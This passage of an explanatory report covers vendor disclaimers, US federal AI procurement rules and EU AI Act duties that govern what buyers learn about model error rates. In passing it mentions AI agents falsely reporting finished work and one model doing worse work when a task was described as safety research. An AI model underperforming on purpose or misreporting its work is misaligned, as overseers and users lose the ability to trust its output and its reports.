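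OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that content will be accurate. OpenAI has since updated the agreement, but ConductAtlas quotes the same disclaimer in its 2026 record. Products for a single industry can carry similar disclaimers. Microsoft states in the *Transparency Note* for its healthcare agent service that the accuracy and reliability of the information "may vary and are not guaranteed". According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added disclaimers for its financial services products in September 2026.

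Anthropic and OpenAI also cap most claims at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Suppose an integrator paid $50,000 in fees and the tool's errors led to 20 wrong payouts of $8,000 each, or $160,000. Under the cap, it could recover at most $50,000. It would probably get nothing, because it would first have to show that the developer had broken a promise, and neither developer promises accuracy.

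The insurer is in an even weaker position because its contract is with the integrator. Under OpenAI's agreement, if a third party sues OpenAI over an application the integrator built, the integrator has to cover OpenAI's costs. An integrator with this risk has a strong reason to put a similar disclaimer in its own contract with the insurer.

When a model is sold through other companies, its vendor's disclaimers reach buyers more reliably than its error rates do. Anthropic requires customers to pass on its warning about factual claims to their own users. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, part of a database of contract language, includes three software agreements that do so nearly word for word and also bind the software buyer to the latest version of Anthropic's terms. With some resellers, the buyer agrees to the vendor's terms directly. American government bodies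 that buy Claude through Carahsoft, for example, place the order with Carahsoft but have terms of service with Anthropic. None of these terms requires anyone to pass on a system card or a test result.

A disclaimer and a disclosure both admit that the model makes mistakes, but a disclaimer settles who bears the loss and applies equally to every output. A statement that outputs may be false is true of a model that errs once in 10,000 answers and of one that errs every other time, so it can't help a buyer choose between them or help an adjuster decide what to check. If the vendor disclosed that handwritten records cause most of the errors, the adjuster could check those first.

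Anthropic describes confident errors more clearly to consumers than to businesses. Its business terms tell customers only to check outputs, while its consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, warn that outputs may be materially wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail". The consumer warning is still level 1, but it tells readers not to treat detail as a sign of accuracy.

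### What security questionnaires cover

Before signing, large buyers usually send the vendor a security questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a widely used form for cloud services, made up of yes-or-no questions about a supplier's controls, such as encryption and access to data. Vendors often support their answers with audit reports and certificates. OpenAI's agreement entitles customers to a copy of its latest audit reports once a year, but these cover security policies, procedures and controls.

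AI-specific certificates don't include a product's error rate. Salesforce (2026) lists a certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such a certificate is evidence that the company has a system for finding and handling problems, but a company could hold one even if its product misread a third of all handwritten notes.

Yes-or-no questions work well for encryption, which a supplier either uses or doesn't, but badly for errors. If the insurer adds "Do you test your product for hallucinations?", a vendor that tested ten files can truthfully answer yes, and so can one that tested 10,000 and found serious errors in 9% of them.

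### The vendors' reasons

AWS gives the fullest argument for leaving accuracy figures out. It describes two applications that use Nova 2 Lite to summarise meetings, one from an automatic transcript with errors and irrelevant chatter, and the other from notes that participants typed. The two will probably have different rates of hallucination and omission even if both integrators do everything right, so AWS advises customers to test the model on their own content. Microsoft makes the related point that two people can disagree about how useful the same output is.

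The argument is sound up to a point. Retrieval, filters and fallbacks all affect performance, so no single figure from a developer could show the insurer how its own tool will perform. But results for harmful content also depend on the prompts and filters, and AWS publishes those results with the number of prompts. It could also publish results for factual errors, with separate rates for transcripts and typed notes, since it already knows that the difference matters. Microsoft's point about disagreement applies much more to style and usefulness than to a wrong date.

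Telling customers to run their own tests also works better if they know which areas are likely to be weak. Suppose a tenth of the insurer's files contain handwriting and the tool gets 9% of those wrong. A random sample of 200 files would include about 20 with handwriting, and the insurer would expect about two errors among them, too few to reveal a pattern. If the vendor had named handwriting as a weak area, the insurer could test 100 such files and expect to find nine errors.

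Vendors may also fear that customers will treat a specific statement as a promise. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, warrants that the service will match its documentation "in all material respects", and the disclaimer of accuracy is subject to that warranty. If a vendor under similar terms wrote in its manual that 9% of handwritten records produce a faulty summary, a customer that measured 15% might claim a breach. The customer could not make that claim if the manual said only that "summaries may contain errors". Whether such a claim would succeed depends on what the contract counts as documentation and on the governing law.

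Salesforce appears to manage this risk by putting its publications in separate categories. It counts its model cards as "Documentation" under its main customer agreement, but lists a benchmark that scores AI agents on accuracy and other measures under "Informational Resources". Other vendors could publish error rates the same way, and describe each one as the result of a particular test on particular files rather than a forecast for every customer.

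A vendor that fears making promises also has a much better reason to withhold favourable figures than to withhold weak areas. A vendor that writes "the tool is less reliable on handwritten records" promises less than one that says nothing about handwriting, and a disappointed customer would find it harder to claim it was misled. Competition is a more likely reason for leaving such a sentence out.

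## What United States government buyers require

The United States government buys enough software to set its own terms, whereas a single insurer can seldom persuade a large developer to change its standard contract. Since December 2025, federal agencies have had to ask vendors for documents about the language models they buy. These rules came from an order about political bias, so they cover factual errors mostly as a side issue.

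President Trump signed that order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It restricts agencies to language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. Truth-seeking means that a model must be truthful when users ask for facts and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Read broadly, this principle forbids many confident errors. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, had to turn both principles into purchasing rules.

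### What agencies must request

OMB's director set out those rules in a memorandum known as M-26-04 (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). They cover any language model an agency buys, including one built into another product, but not national security systems. In every solicitation for a language model, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

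1. an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
2. a model card, system card or data card
3. resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
4. a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the two principles.

The second item is the most likely to contain information about errors. Vought notes that cards often include a summary of the training process, the risks the developer identified and scores on standard tests. This describes what developers usually publish but sets no minimum. Suppose a federal benefits agency wants the same kind of claims tool as the insurer. A vendor that built the tool on Gemini 3.8 Flash could meet the request in full with Google DeepMind's card, which warns that the model may hallucinate and refers readers to an earlier card. A vendor that used Claude Opus 5 could also meet it in full,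 with a card that includes measured results on recall.

The other three items add little. A vendor can forbid weapons research in its use policy without disclosing that the model reads handwriting badly. Tutorials may contain practical warnings, but OMB doesn't require any. A general email inbox is enough for the feedback mechanism, and OMB doesn't require the vendor to count or publish the complaints it receives. Agencies must also set up their own process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. These reports could in time become a useful log of errors, though only of the errors staff notice.

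### What agencies may also request

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use of the model requires it. One option that comes close to an error profile is to request test scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy when provided with ambiguous versus straightforward questions", and in some cases scores for several languages.

A benefits officer might ask the tool when a claimant's cover ended. If the file contains two policies, the question is ambiguous, and a good tool would ask which policy the officer means. Suppose the vendor reports 95% accuracy on straightforward questions and 70% on ambiguous ones. The agency then knows a failure condition and how much it lowers accuracy, so it can tell officers to include the policy number in every question. If the vendor also describes the test, this is a level 3 disclosure. The agency should also ask how often, in the remaining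 30% of ambiguous cases, the tool asked for clarification instead of answering wrongly.

Several other optional items concern the causes of errors:

- what the developer did in training that affects how factual the model is and how closely it keeps to its sources
- the standing instructions on how to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory
- features that make the model cite its sources
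- any filters, instructions or further training added by a vendor that didn't develop the model itself.

The last of these would show an agency how the product differs from the model in the developer's card.

Extra requests should concern actions "directly relevant to the Principles". Truth-seeking is one of those principles, so agencies aren't limited to questions about politics. Vought observes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. By the same reasoning, an agency could ask how often a claims tool invents a diagnosis. It may consider the answers when it compares bids, if it discloses this in the solicitation. OMB therefore gives agencies most of the authority they need to obtain an error profile, but also lets them accept only a card.

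### Resellers, enforcement and expiry

Government agencies often buy models through resellers and integrators. Vought accepts that the information available in those cases will depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate, and tells agencies to take this into account when applying the rules.

Some allowance for resellers is reasonable, since they can't report on tests they never ran. But this one relaxes the rules at the stage where error rates tend to be left out. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2, for example, didn't reach ServiceNow's customers. OMB could have limited the allowance to unpublished information, because any reseller can forward a card that is already on the developer's website.

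Enforcement has a similar weakness. Agencies should state in the contract which of these requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But a vendor that supplies a vague card hasn't violated the contract, because the agency asked only for a card.

The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Agencies should add its terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts.

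M-26-04 supplements M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 general guidance on buying AI. Citing that guidance, Vought tells agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components to a product under contract. These disclosures would help a buyer whose tool has changed since testing, though an updated card can be as vague as the original. In M-25-22, OMB also told agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts, and the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted its own contract clause in response, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

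### The GSA clause and its three versions

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, so a clause in its contracts can apply to much of the government. On 6 March 2026, it published a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would let an agency request a vendor's documents on known biases, "limitations, truthfulness concerns, and performance metrics". M-26-04 has no equally direct request for information about how a model fails.

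Two restrictions would have reduced the draft's value. It required vendors to supply only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". A vendor that had never tested its tool on handwritten records would have had no such results to hand over, and one with unflattering internal measurements could have argued that they weren't commercial documentation. The draft also required agencies to keep confidential documents private, so an insurer considering the same tool would have learned nothing from them.

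In a separate paragraph, GSA expected contractors to make commercial efforts to evaluate their systems regularly against verified factual sources. The paragraph would have required them to measure errors but didn't require anyone to report the results.

After many objections, GSA published a second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. It announced the final version on 28 September, effective 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its regulations that applies while formal rulemaking continues, so the wording may change again.

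| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | Contractor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Documents on request | Include limitations, truthfulness concerns and metrics | Trade secrets exempt | Include documents and testing methods tied to the principles |
| Notice that a change made outputs less truthful | 7 days after the contractor identifies it | 7 days, or as soon as practicable if the change was unplanned | 7 days |
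| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose them | The same, except when an agency acts against a contractor for bias | Right kept |
| Contractor's liability for removing a failed system | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set for each contract | Capped at 25% of the order |

(The June column draws on two law firms' accounts: Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).)

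It isn't clear whether the final text keeps the March list of limitations, truthfulness concerns and metrics. The news site FedScoop reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), an article on reactions to the final text, that contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA had cut the list of principles. A description of testing methods is useful, but it needn't include the results. An agency that wants known limitations and error rates would do better to ask for them in its solicitation, which M-26-04 allows, than to rely on the general clause.

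### Accuracy and uncertainty

Under the final clause, as quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model so that it prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Because the clause only requires reasonable efforts, the contractor hasn't necessarily broken the contract if the claims tool alters a fact in 9% of its summaries. The agency would have to show that a reasonable contractor would have done more, which would be much easier with a published error rate for comparable tools.

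In the words of the 2025 executive order, the same sentence also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The requirement therefore depends on the evidence, not on how likely the model is to be wrong. If a claim file gives two dates for an accident, the tool should point out the conflict. But if a doctor's note plainly states a dose of 15 mg and the tool reads it as 75 mg, the information is complete and consistent, so the wording arguably doesn't require any sign of doubt. Many misread documents and most false reports of finished work fall outside the requirement for the same reason.

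The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This override probably doesn't turn the vendors' disclaimers into guarantees. The two terms need not conflict, because a company can make reasonable efforts towards accuracy without promising accurate output.

### Notice of changes

Contractors must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). This is valuable to buyers because vendors rarely volunteer that a new version is worse at something.

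The seven days start when the contractor discovers the change, even if the change happened earlier. If a contractor updates its tool on 1 March and discovers on 20 April that summaries have become less accurate, it has until 27 April to tell the agency, which will by then have used the worse version for 57 days. If the contractor never checks for changes, the seven days never start. Zava, who writes about technology management, would still copy the term into private contracts, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

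Contractors also have to decide what counts as less truthful. Claude Opus 5 gives both more right and more wrong answers from memory than Opus 4.8. A contractor that switched to Opus 5 could cite its higher accuracy and conclude that no notice was due, but the agency might disagree. The agency can avoid this dispute by stating in its order which error rate the contractor should track and how large an increase requires notice.

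Before a model is replaced entirely, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to notify the government within five business days and use best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available.

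In a case Zava gives, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that waited the full five business days would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving it 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the agency has its test files ready, but not if it must first assemble them.

### The government's own tests

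The final clause lets the government run its own automated tests of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses (Will). The tests cover the system as deployed and configured for government users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools to run them (Zava). The government can also suspend use of the model at any time.

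This is the strongest right in the clause for confident errors. A test of the deployed system covers the model, the integrator's additions and any requests that go to a fallback model. An agency could therefore measure the error rate of the product its staff use, a figure no vendor has published.

But the clause gives agencies only access. Someone still has to collect suitable files, establish the right answers and mark the results. Zava describes the evaluation window as "just a countdown" for a buyer without its own tests, and an agency that does none of this work gains nothing from the access.

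The choice of test matters too. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports checking models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. An agency would need to score factual errors separately from ideology to show a benefits officer how often the tool gets a date wrong.

Agencies can also ask for records of what an agent did. The contractor must provide a summary of the recorded intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved and which model handled each request. The benefits agency could use this record to check whether an agent that announced a payment had sent it, or to find the claims that a fallback model had summarised. The summary has to cover only steps that the system performs and records. GSA cautions that it is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it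 would not show the agency why the tool misread a document.

### Objections, and what became of them

Contractors objected most strongly to the unbiased AI principles. BSA, which represents software companies, called GSA's version infeasible. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the later changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". In the final clause, GSA dropped the list of principles and replaced the duty to ensure truthful output with a duty to make reasonable efforts.

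The revision reduced the risk of political misuse, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed it for that reason. But the revision also weakened the duty to be accurate, although accuracy is much easier to test than neutrality. Two fair-minded testers may disagree about whether an answer on immigration policy is neutral, but they can both look up the date of an operation. GSA could have kept a stricter standard for questions with verifiable answers.

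A second objection was to secret tests. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that under the June draft a contractor might not learn how the government had tested its model until the agency was moving to end the contract. It predicted that companies would raise their prices to cover the risk and that small firms would avoid these contracts. But it accepted the reason for secrecy, which is that companies could otherwise build models to pass a particular test.

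The association therefore asked for a general description of the tests at signing and a fixed period to correct any failure. Describing tests of factual accuracy would have little downside for the government. An agency could announce that it will use 500 scanned medical records and count altered dates, diagnoses and amounts, without showing anyone the records. Vendors would then have a reason to improve how their models read handwriting before the test.

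Will's account of the final clause mentions no duty to describe tests in advance. GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so a contractor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order. That money covers removing the system, not benefits the agency paid wrongly because of the system's errors.

Integrators complained instead that they can't answer for models that other companies built. BSA wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers and exempt most companies that only provide a service based on a model. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that some developers might not know that their model supports a federal contract.

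GSA compromised with them. The main contractor remains responsible, but it now has to make best efforts when it chooses and oversees its subcontractors. Only subcontractors that handle government data have to accept the clause's terms. That rule suits GSA's main purpose, protecting data, but works less well for getting information about errors. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, and never handles the agency's data, may know more than anyone about the model's weaknesses but have no obligation to the agency. The contractor would have to get that information from the developer's public documents or find it by testing.

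The Association for Competitive Technology also argued that the June draft defined "material change" too broadly, because it covered any modification that "could affect" the trustworthiness, security or operation of a system. Contractors may change their software many times a day, and an agency that received a notice for each change would soon stop reading the notices. The seven-day duty in the final clause applies to changes that make outputs materially worse, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know.

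GSA conceded less on timing. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had asked for the requirements to be phased in, but the clause took effect three weeks after GSA announced it.

Critics outside the industry worried that the rules required too little. In March 2026, Hickok objected in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, that vendors evaluate themselves. M-26-04 is open to this criticism because developers provide the cards, vendors provide the optional test scores, and OMB doesn't require an outside evaluator for either. A developer can report only the tests on which its model does well.

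The government's right to run its own tests would free agencies from relying on results from questions the vendor chose, but only if they have the staff and files to run them. The clause granting this right has been in force only since October.

The table rates each instrument by the level of specificity a buyer would get. The third column gives the least a vendor could supply and still comply, and the fourth gives the most an agency could realistically obtain.

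| Instrument | What it provides on errors | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04, required documents | A card, with no rules on what it says about errors | None | 3, if the developer's card includes error rates |
| M-26-04, optional items | Scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions | None, if the agency doesn't ask | 3 |
| M-25-22, as cited in M-26-04 | New disclosures when a product changes | None | 3, if the original disclosures had rates |
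| GSA clause, March draft | Existing documents on limitations, truthfulness concerns and metrics | None, if no such documents exist | 3 |
| GSA clause, final: documents | Documentation and testing methods tied to the principles | None | 3, if the vendor includes results |
| GSA clause, final: notice of changes | Negative effects of a change, and how the contractor evaluated it | 1 | 3 |
| GSA clause, final: government tests | Access to the deployed system | None | 4, if the agency runs the tests and the tool gives confidence figures |

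## What European law and health software rules require

M-26-04 and the GSA clause apply only to US government purchases. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in July 2026, applies to companies that sell AI systems in Europe, whoever buys them. Starting in December 2027, it will come close to requiring sellers to disclose failure conditions, but only for a minority of AI systems.

The Act calls the company that puts its name on an AI system the *provider*, and the organisation that uses the system the *deployer*. For the claims tool, the integrator is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses under Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, or AI in products that already have their own safety laws under Annex I, such as medical devices. When the European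 Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The claims tool may well be in that 85%. In insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not summaries of car accident claims. If the insurer also wanted a tool that reads applicants' medical records and grades their risk for health cover, that tool would be high-risk, and its provider would have to meet the duties below.

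### What Article 13 requires

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use. In them, the provider must state the level of accuracy that it has tested and that the deployer can expect, and name the metrics. It must also describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level.

This is nearly a duty to disclose failure conditions. A provider that knows its tool misreads handwriting has to say so, and a general warning that outputs may contain errors isn't enough. Under M-26-04, a vendor can comply with a card that names no weak area.

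But Article 13 doesn't expressly require the provider to measure how much each circumstance lowers accuracy. Suppose the integrator tests the risk-grading tool on 1,000 files. The tool gets 32 of the 800 typed files wrong (4%) and 30 of the 200 handwritten ones (15%), for a total of 62 errors. The instructions could read: "The tool grades 94% of files correctly. Accuracy may be lower for handwritten records." This combines a level 3 average with a level 2 weak area. If half of the insurer's own files are handwritten, it should expect errors in 9.5% of them, not 6%, but it can't calculate that from the instructions.

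The wording may also favour a provider that hasn't looked for problems. The provider must disclose circumstances that affect accuracy if they are "known *and* foreseeable". On a literal reading, a provider that never tested handwriting could leave it out, because it doesn't know that handwriting lowers accuracy. A separate paragraph covers any "known *or* foreseeable" circumstance, but only if it may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A court might read the two phrases the same way, and a wrong risk grade could affect someone's rights, which could bring it under the separate paragraph anyway. Still, an insurer would be wise to ask which conditions the provider tested, as well as which ones it found to affect accuracy.

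Accuracy can also hide confident errors. If a provider reports only the share of right answers, model A from the earlier comparison looks better than model B, even though B gives far fewer wrong ones. Article 13 does not require providers to report wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Some further items are required only "when appropriate" or "where applicable", including the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. An input specification could be a useful warning. If the provider states in the instructions that the tool accepts printed records in Polish, the insurer knows that the provider did not intend it for handwritten notes or German records.

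Article 13 doesn't mention confidence or calibration. The closest requirement is for information that helps deployers "interpret the output" and use it appropriately. If the tool attaches "90% sure" to a grade, the insurer can't interpret that figure without knowing how often such grades are right, so there is a good argument that the provider must explain it. But a tool that shows no confidence figure wouldn't need to add one. So Article 13 gets a buyer to level 3 for the average, and to level 4 only if the product already gives confidence scores and regulators accept this argument.

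Regulators have yet to settle much of the detail. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, finds many open questions in both that article and Article 13. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards on accuracy and on information for users. In May, however, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) listed only three standards that had reached public consultation, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. A standard that required a separate error rate for each named circumstance would close the largest gap in Article 13 without a change in the law.

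### When the duty starts

Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026. The delay in writing standards was one reason why the EU postponed it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including the risk-grading tool
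- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, including medical devices.

Older systems may stay exempt for longer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. If the integrator launches the risk-grading tool in October 2027 and doesn't change its design, the insurer may never have a right to Article 13 instructions. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, but the article doesn't specify this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

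Makers of regulated products may get a further exemption. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit several duties, including those in Article 13, where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by August 2027, so a hospital buying an AI-based device can't yet be sure which rules will govern the information it receives.

For the next year, a buyer can use Article 13 mainly as a model for its own contract. An insurer that signs in 2027 could require the integrator to supply instructions that meet Article 13 from the first day of use. An integrator that plans to keep selling high-risk systems will have to prepare most of this information anyway.

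### What model developers must hand over

The integrator can measure how often its own tool fails, but it may need the developer's help to find out why. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These rules have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give integrators enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of their models. *Annex XII* lists the 11 items they must provide at a minimum, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include error rates, weak areas or test results.

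The developer has to state the maximum input size, so an integrator can tell whether a 300-page file will fit, but not whether the model starts to miss facts after page 50. The developer also has to describe the data it used for testing, where applicable, but doesn't have to report how the model scored on that data.

Developers must document their test results for the authorities, but not for the companies that build on their models. Article 53 requires every developer to record "the results of its evaluation" and give them to the authorities on request. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* shows that the documentation must also cover the method for identifying limitations. The authorities must keep this information confidential.

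The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* follows the same pattern, with boxes showing who gets each answer. It is part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers may sign to help show that they meet Article 53.

| Information in the form | Authorities, on request | Integrators |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | Yes |
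| Origin of the training data, such as web pages or user data | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | No |
| Error rates, weak areas or calibration | No such field | No such field |

The fourth row is the most frustrating for a buyer. An integrator in Warsaw would know where to test first if it knew how the data covered Polish medical text. The developer has to describe this in about 200 words, but the form doesn't require sharing the description with integrators. Developers also report the energy used for training to two significant figures, but the form has no field for how often the model is wrong.

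Even the field on uses lets developers describe either the uses they intend or those they restrict. A developer can therefore list translation, data analysis and customer support without mentioning any task the model does badly.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits developers that sign it to answer integrators' requests for information beyond the form when that information is necessary to understand the model's limitations or to comply with the Act. Developers must normally reply within 14 days and publish a contact address for such requests. This is the most useful provision for tracing a confident error. An integrator could ask, for instance, how often the model adds unsupported facts when it summarises Polish documents, and whether the developer has separate figures for scanned text.

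The developer can still withhold trade secrets, and the promise seems to cover only information it already has. A developer that has never tested Polish summaries could truthfully answer that it has no figures. But some developers probably have unpublished figures, such as Anthropic's recall scores by topic for Opus 5.

An integrator could also argue that the form alone isn't enough. Article 53 requires information that both gives a good understanding of limitations and contains the items in Annex XII, so the annex sets a minimum. The code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers can reply that they can't foresee every use, and that answering specific questions works better than sending every integrator hundreds of irrelevant results. That defence of a short form is reasonable only if integrators know what to ask. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did worse work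 when the user described the task as safety research, and few integrators would think to ask about that.

An integrator that gets no answer can complain to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers and can fine them. The insurer can't complain itself, because the code's promise and the Act's complaint procedure apply only to companies that build AI systems, so it has to ask the integrator to put the question to the developer. Many developers of freely downloadable models don't owe integrators this documentation, since Article 53 exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

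### Who can supply the missing figures

The integrator of the risk-grading tool reaches a developer's model through a cloud platform, adds scanning software and standing instructions, and sells the tool to the insurer in Warsaw. From December 2027, the integrator needs an accuracy figure and a list of circumstances for the tool's instructions for use, but Annex XII doesn't require the developer to supply either.

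Only the integrator can measure the finished tool's error rates before sale. It controls the scanner, the instructions and the test, so it can measure the 4% rate for typed files and the 15% rate for handwritten ones without the developer's permission or internal results. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the research centre CERRE, Schnurr (2026) agrees that a provider can in principle test the final system independently. He adds that information from suppliers helps the provider find what triggers the errors.

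The developer may know about triggers that a test of 1,000 files would miss. Suppose the model confuses two drugs with similar names, and these drugs appear in one file in 500. The integrator's test would contain about two such files, and even if the tool got both wrong, the integrator would probably treat them as isolated mistakes. A developer that had seen the same confusion across many customers could warn the integrator. The developer would also be the first to know that an update had made the model worse at reading tables.

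The insurer knows how common each condition is in its own files. If it tells the integrator that half its records are handwritten, the integrator can calculate this customer's error rate of 9.5%. The insurer can also find conditions that neither of the other companies thought of, such as a regional hospital's unusual abbreviations. So no single company can complete the error profile, but the integrator can complete most of it and is legally required to publish the result.

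Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The agreement must enable the provider to comply fully with the Act. According to Osborne Clarke, breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

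Schnurr suggests what a supplier might include in such an agreement:

- the average performance of the model or component
- how much performance varies with the input, over time and between settings
- events that may make it worse
- how the supplier measured performance
- errors that may arise in the model or in its surroundings.

This is very close to an error profile, and an integrator could copy it into a contract today. But these are proposals for discussion, not legal requirements, and Schnurr says only that suppliers "may" provide the information. He also notes that suppliers may regard performance data as commercially sensitive, and gives it as an example of what the parties could exchange under a confidentiality agreement. The integrator might then know exactly when the model fails but be unable to show the insurer the evidence. Article 13 would still oblige the integrator to describe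 when the model fails, so the agreement should allow it to disclose the model's weak areas even if the test results stay secret.

The written agreement raises a practical problem because the integrator's contract may be with the cloud platform and not the developer. An agent may also call a web search engine run by a company that doesn't know the agent exists. Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along existing contracts, from developer to platform to integrator. He would limit the duty in Article 25 to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, he argues, rules for risky uses would spread to ordinary digital services, and suppliers might refuse to serve high-risk customers.

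This makes sense for a search engine but is risky for the main model, which shapes nearly every output. Even OpenAI's public error rate for GPT-5.2 got lost on the way to ServiceNow's customers, and a chain of private agreements could lose information just as easily. Schnurr accepts that the Act is largely silent about what companies further up the chain owe each other, and asks for official guidance. He also suggests a principle that would help here: the more a component influences the system's risks, the more information the provider can legitimately request. (Apple and Microsoft, both of which could face such requests, are among the companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, but Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.)

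The Act explicitly mentions failure in one case, when a company puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use and so becomes its provider. For example, an insurer that used an ordinary office chatbot to grade health insurance applicants could have all the duties of a provider. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has required the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", where relevant to compliance, and to give it access for testing.

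This is the Act's plainest duty to disclose weak areas, but it doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that doesn't want to share its error data has a strong reason to add a sentence saying so to its terms. Microsoft already advises customers to avoid uses that could affect someone's access to insurance, though a regulator might not treat advice as a clear prohibition. A buyer should therefore check the vendor's terms before using a general tool for anything on the Annex III list, because the buyer may be taking on a provider's duties with no right to the information needed to meet them.

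### Model clauses for public buyers

European public bodies can also get this information by contract. In March 2025, a Commission-supported network of public buyers published updated model contract clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Their use is voluntary. The full version closely follows the Act's high-risk requirements, so the supplier must provide technical documentation and instructions for use, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

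The most valuable part for a buyer is an annex where the two sides specify that accuracy level. They could write "95% accuracy", which would repeat the weakness of Article 13, or they could set separate maximum error rates for typed and handwritten records and state the number of files in the acceptance test. The clauses leave that choice to the parties, so a public body that doesn't know its own weak areas will probably write down a single average.

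A private insurer can borrow the same wording, but it would have to add its own terms on payment and liability, which the clauses don't cover. It would also have to check the clauses' references to the Act, because the clauses predate the 2026 amendments. Their main advantage is that they let a contract require documentation now, when the law won't require it until December 2027.

### Health software in the United States

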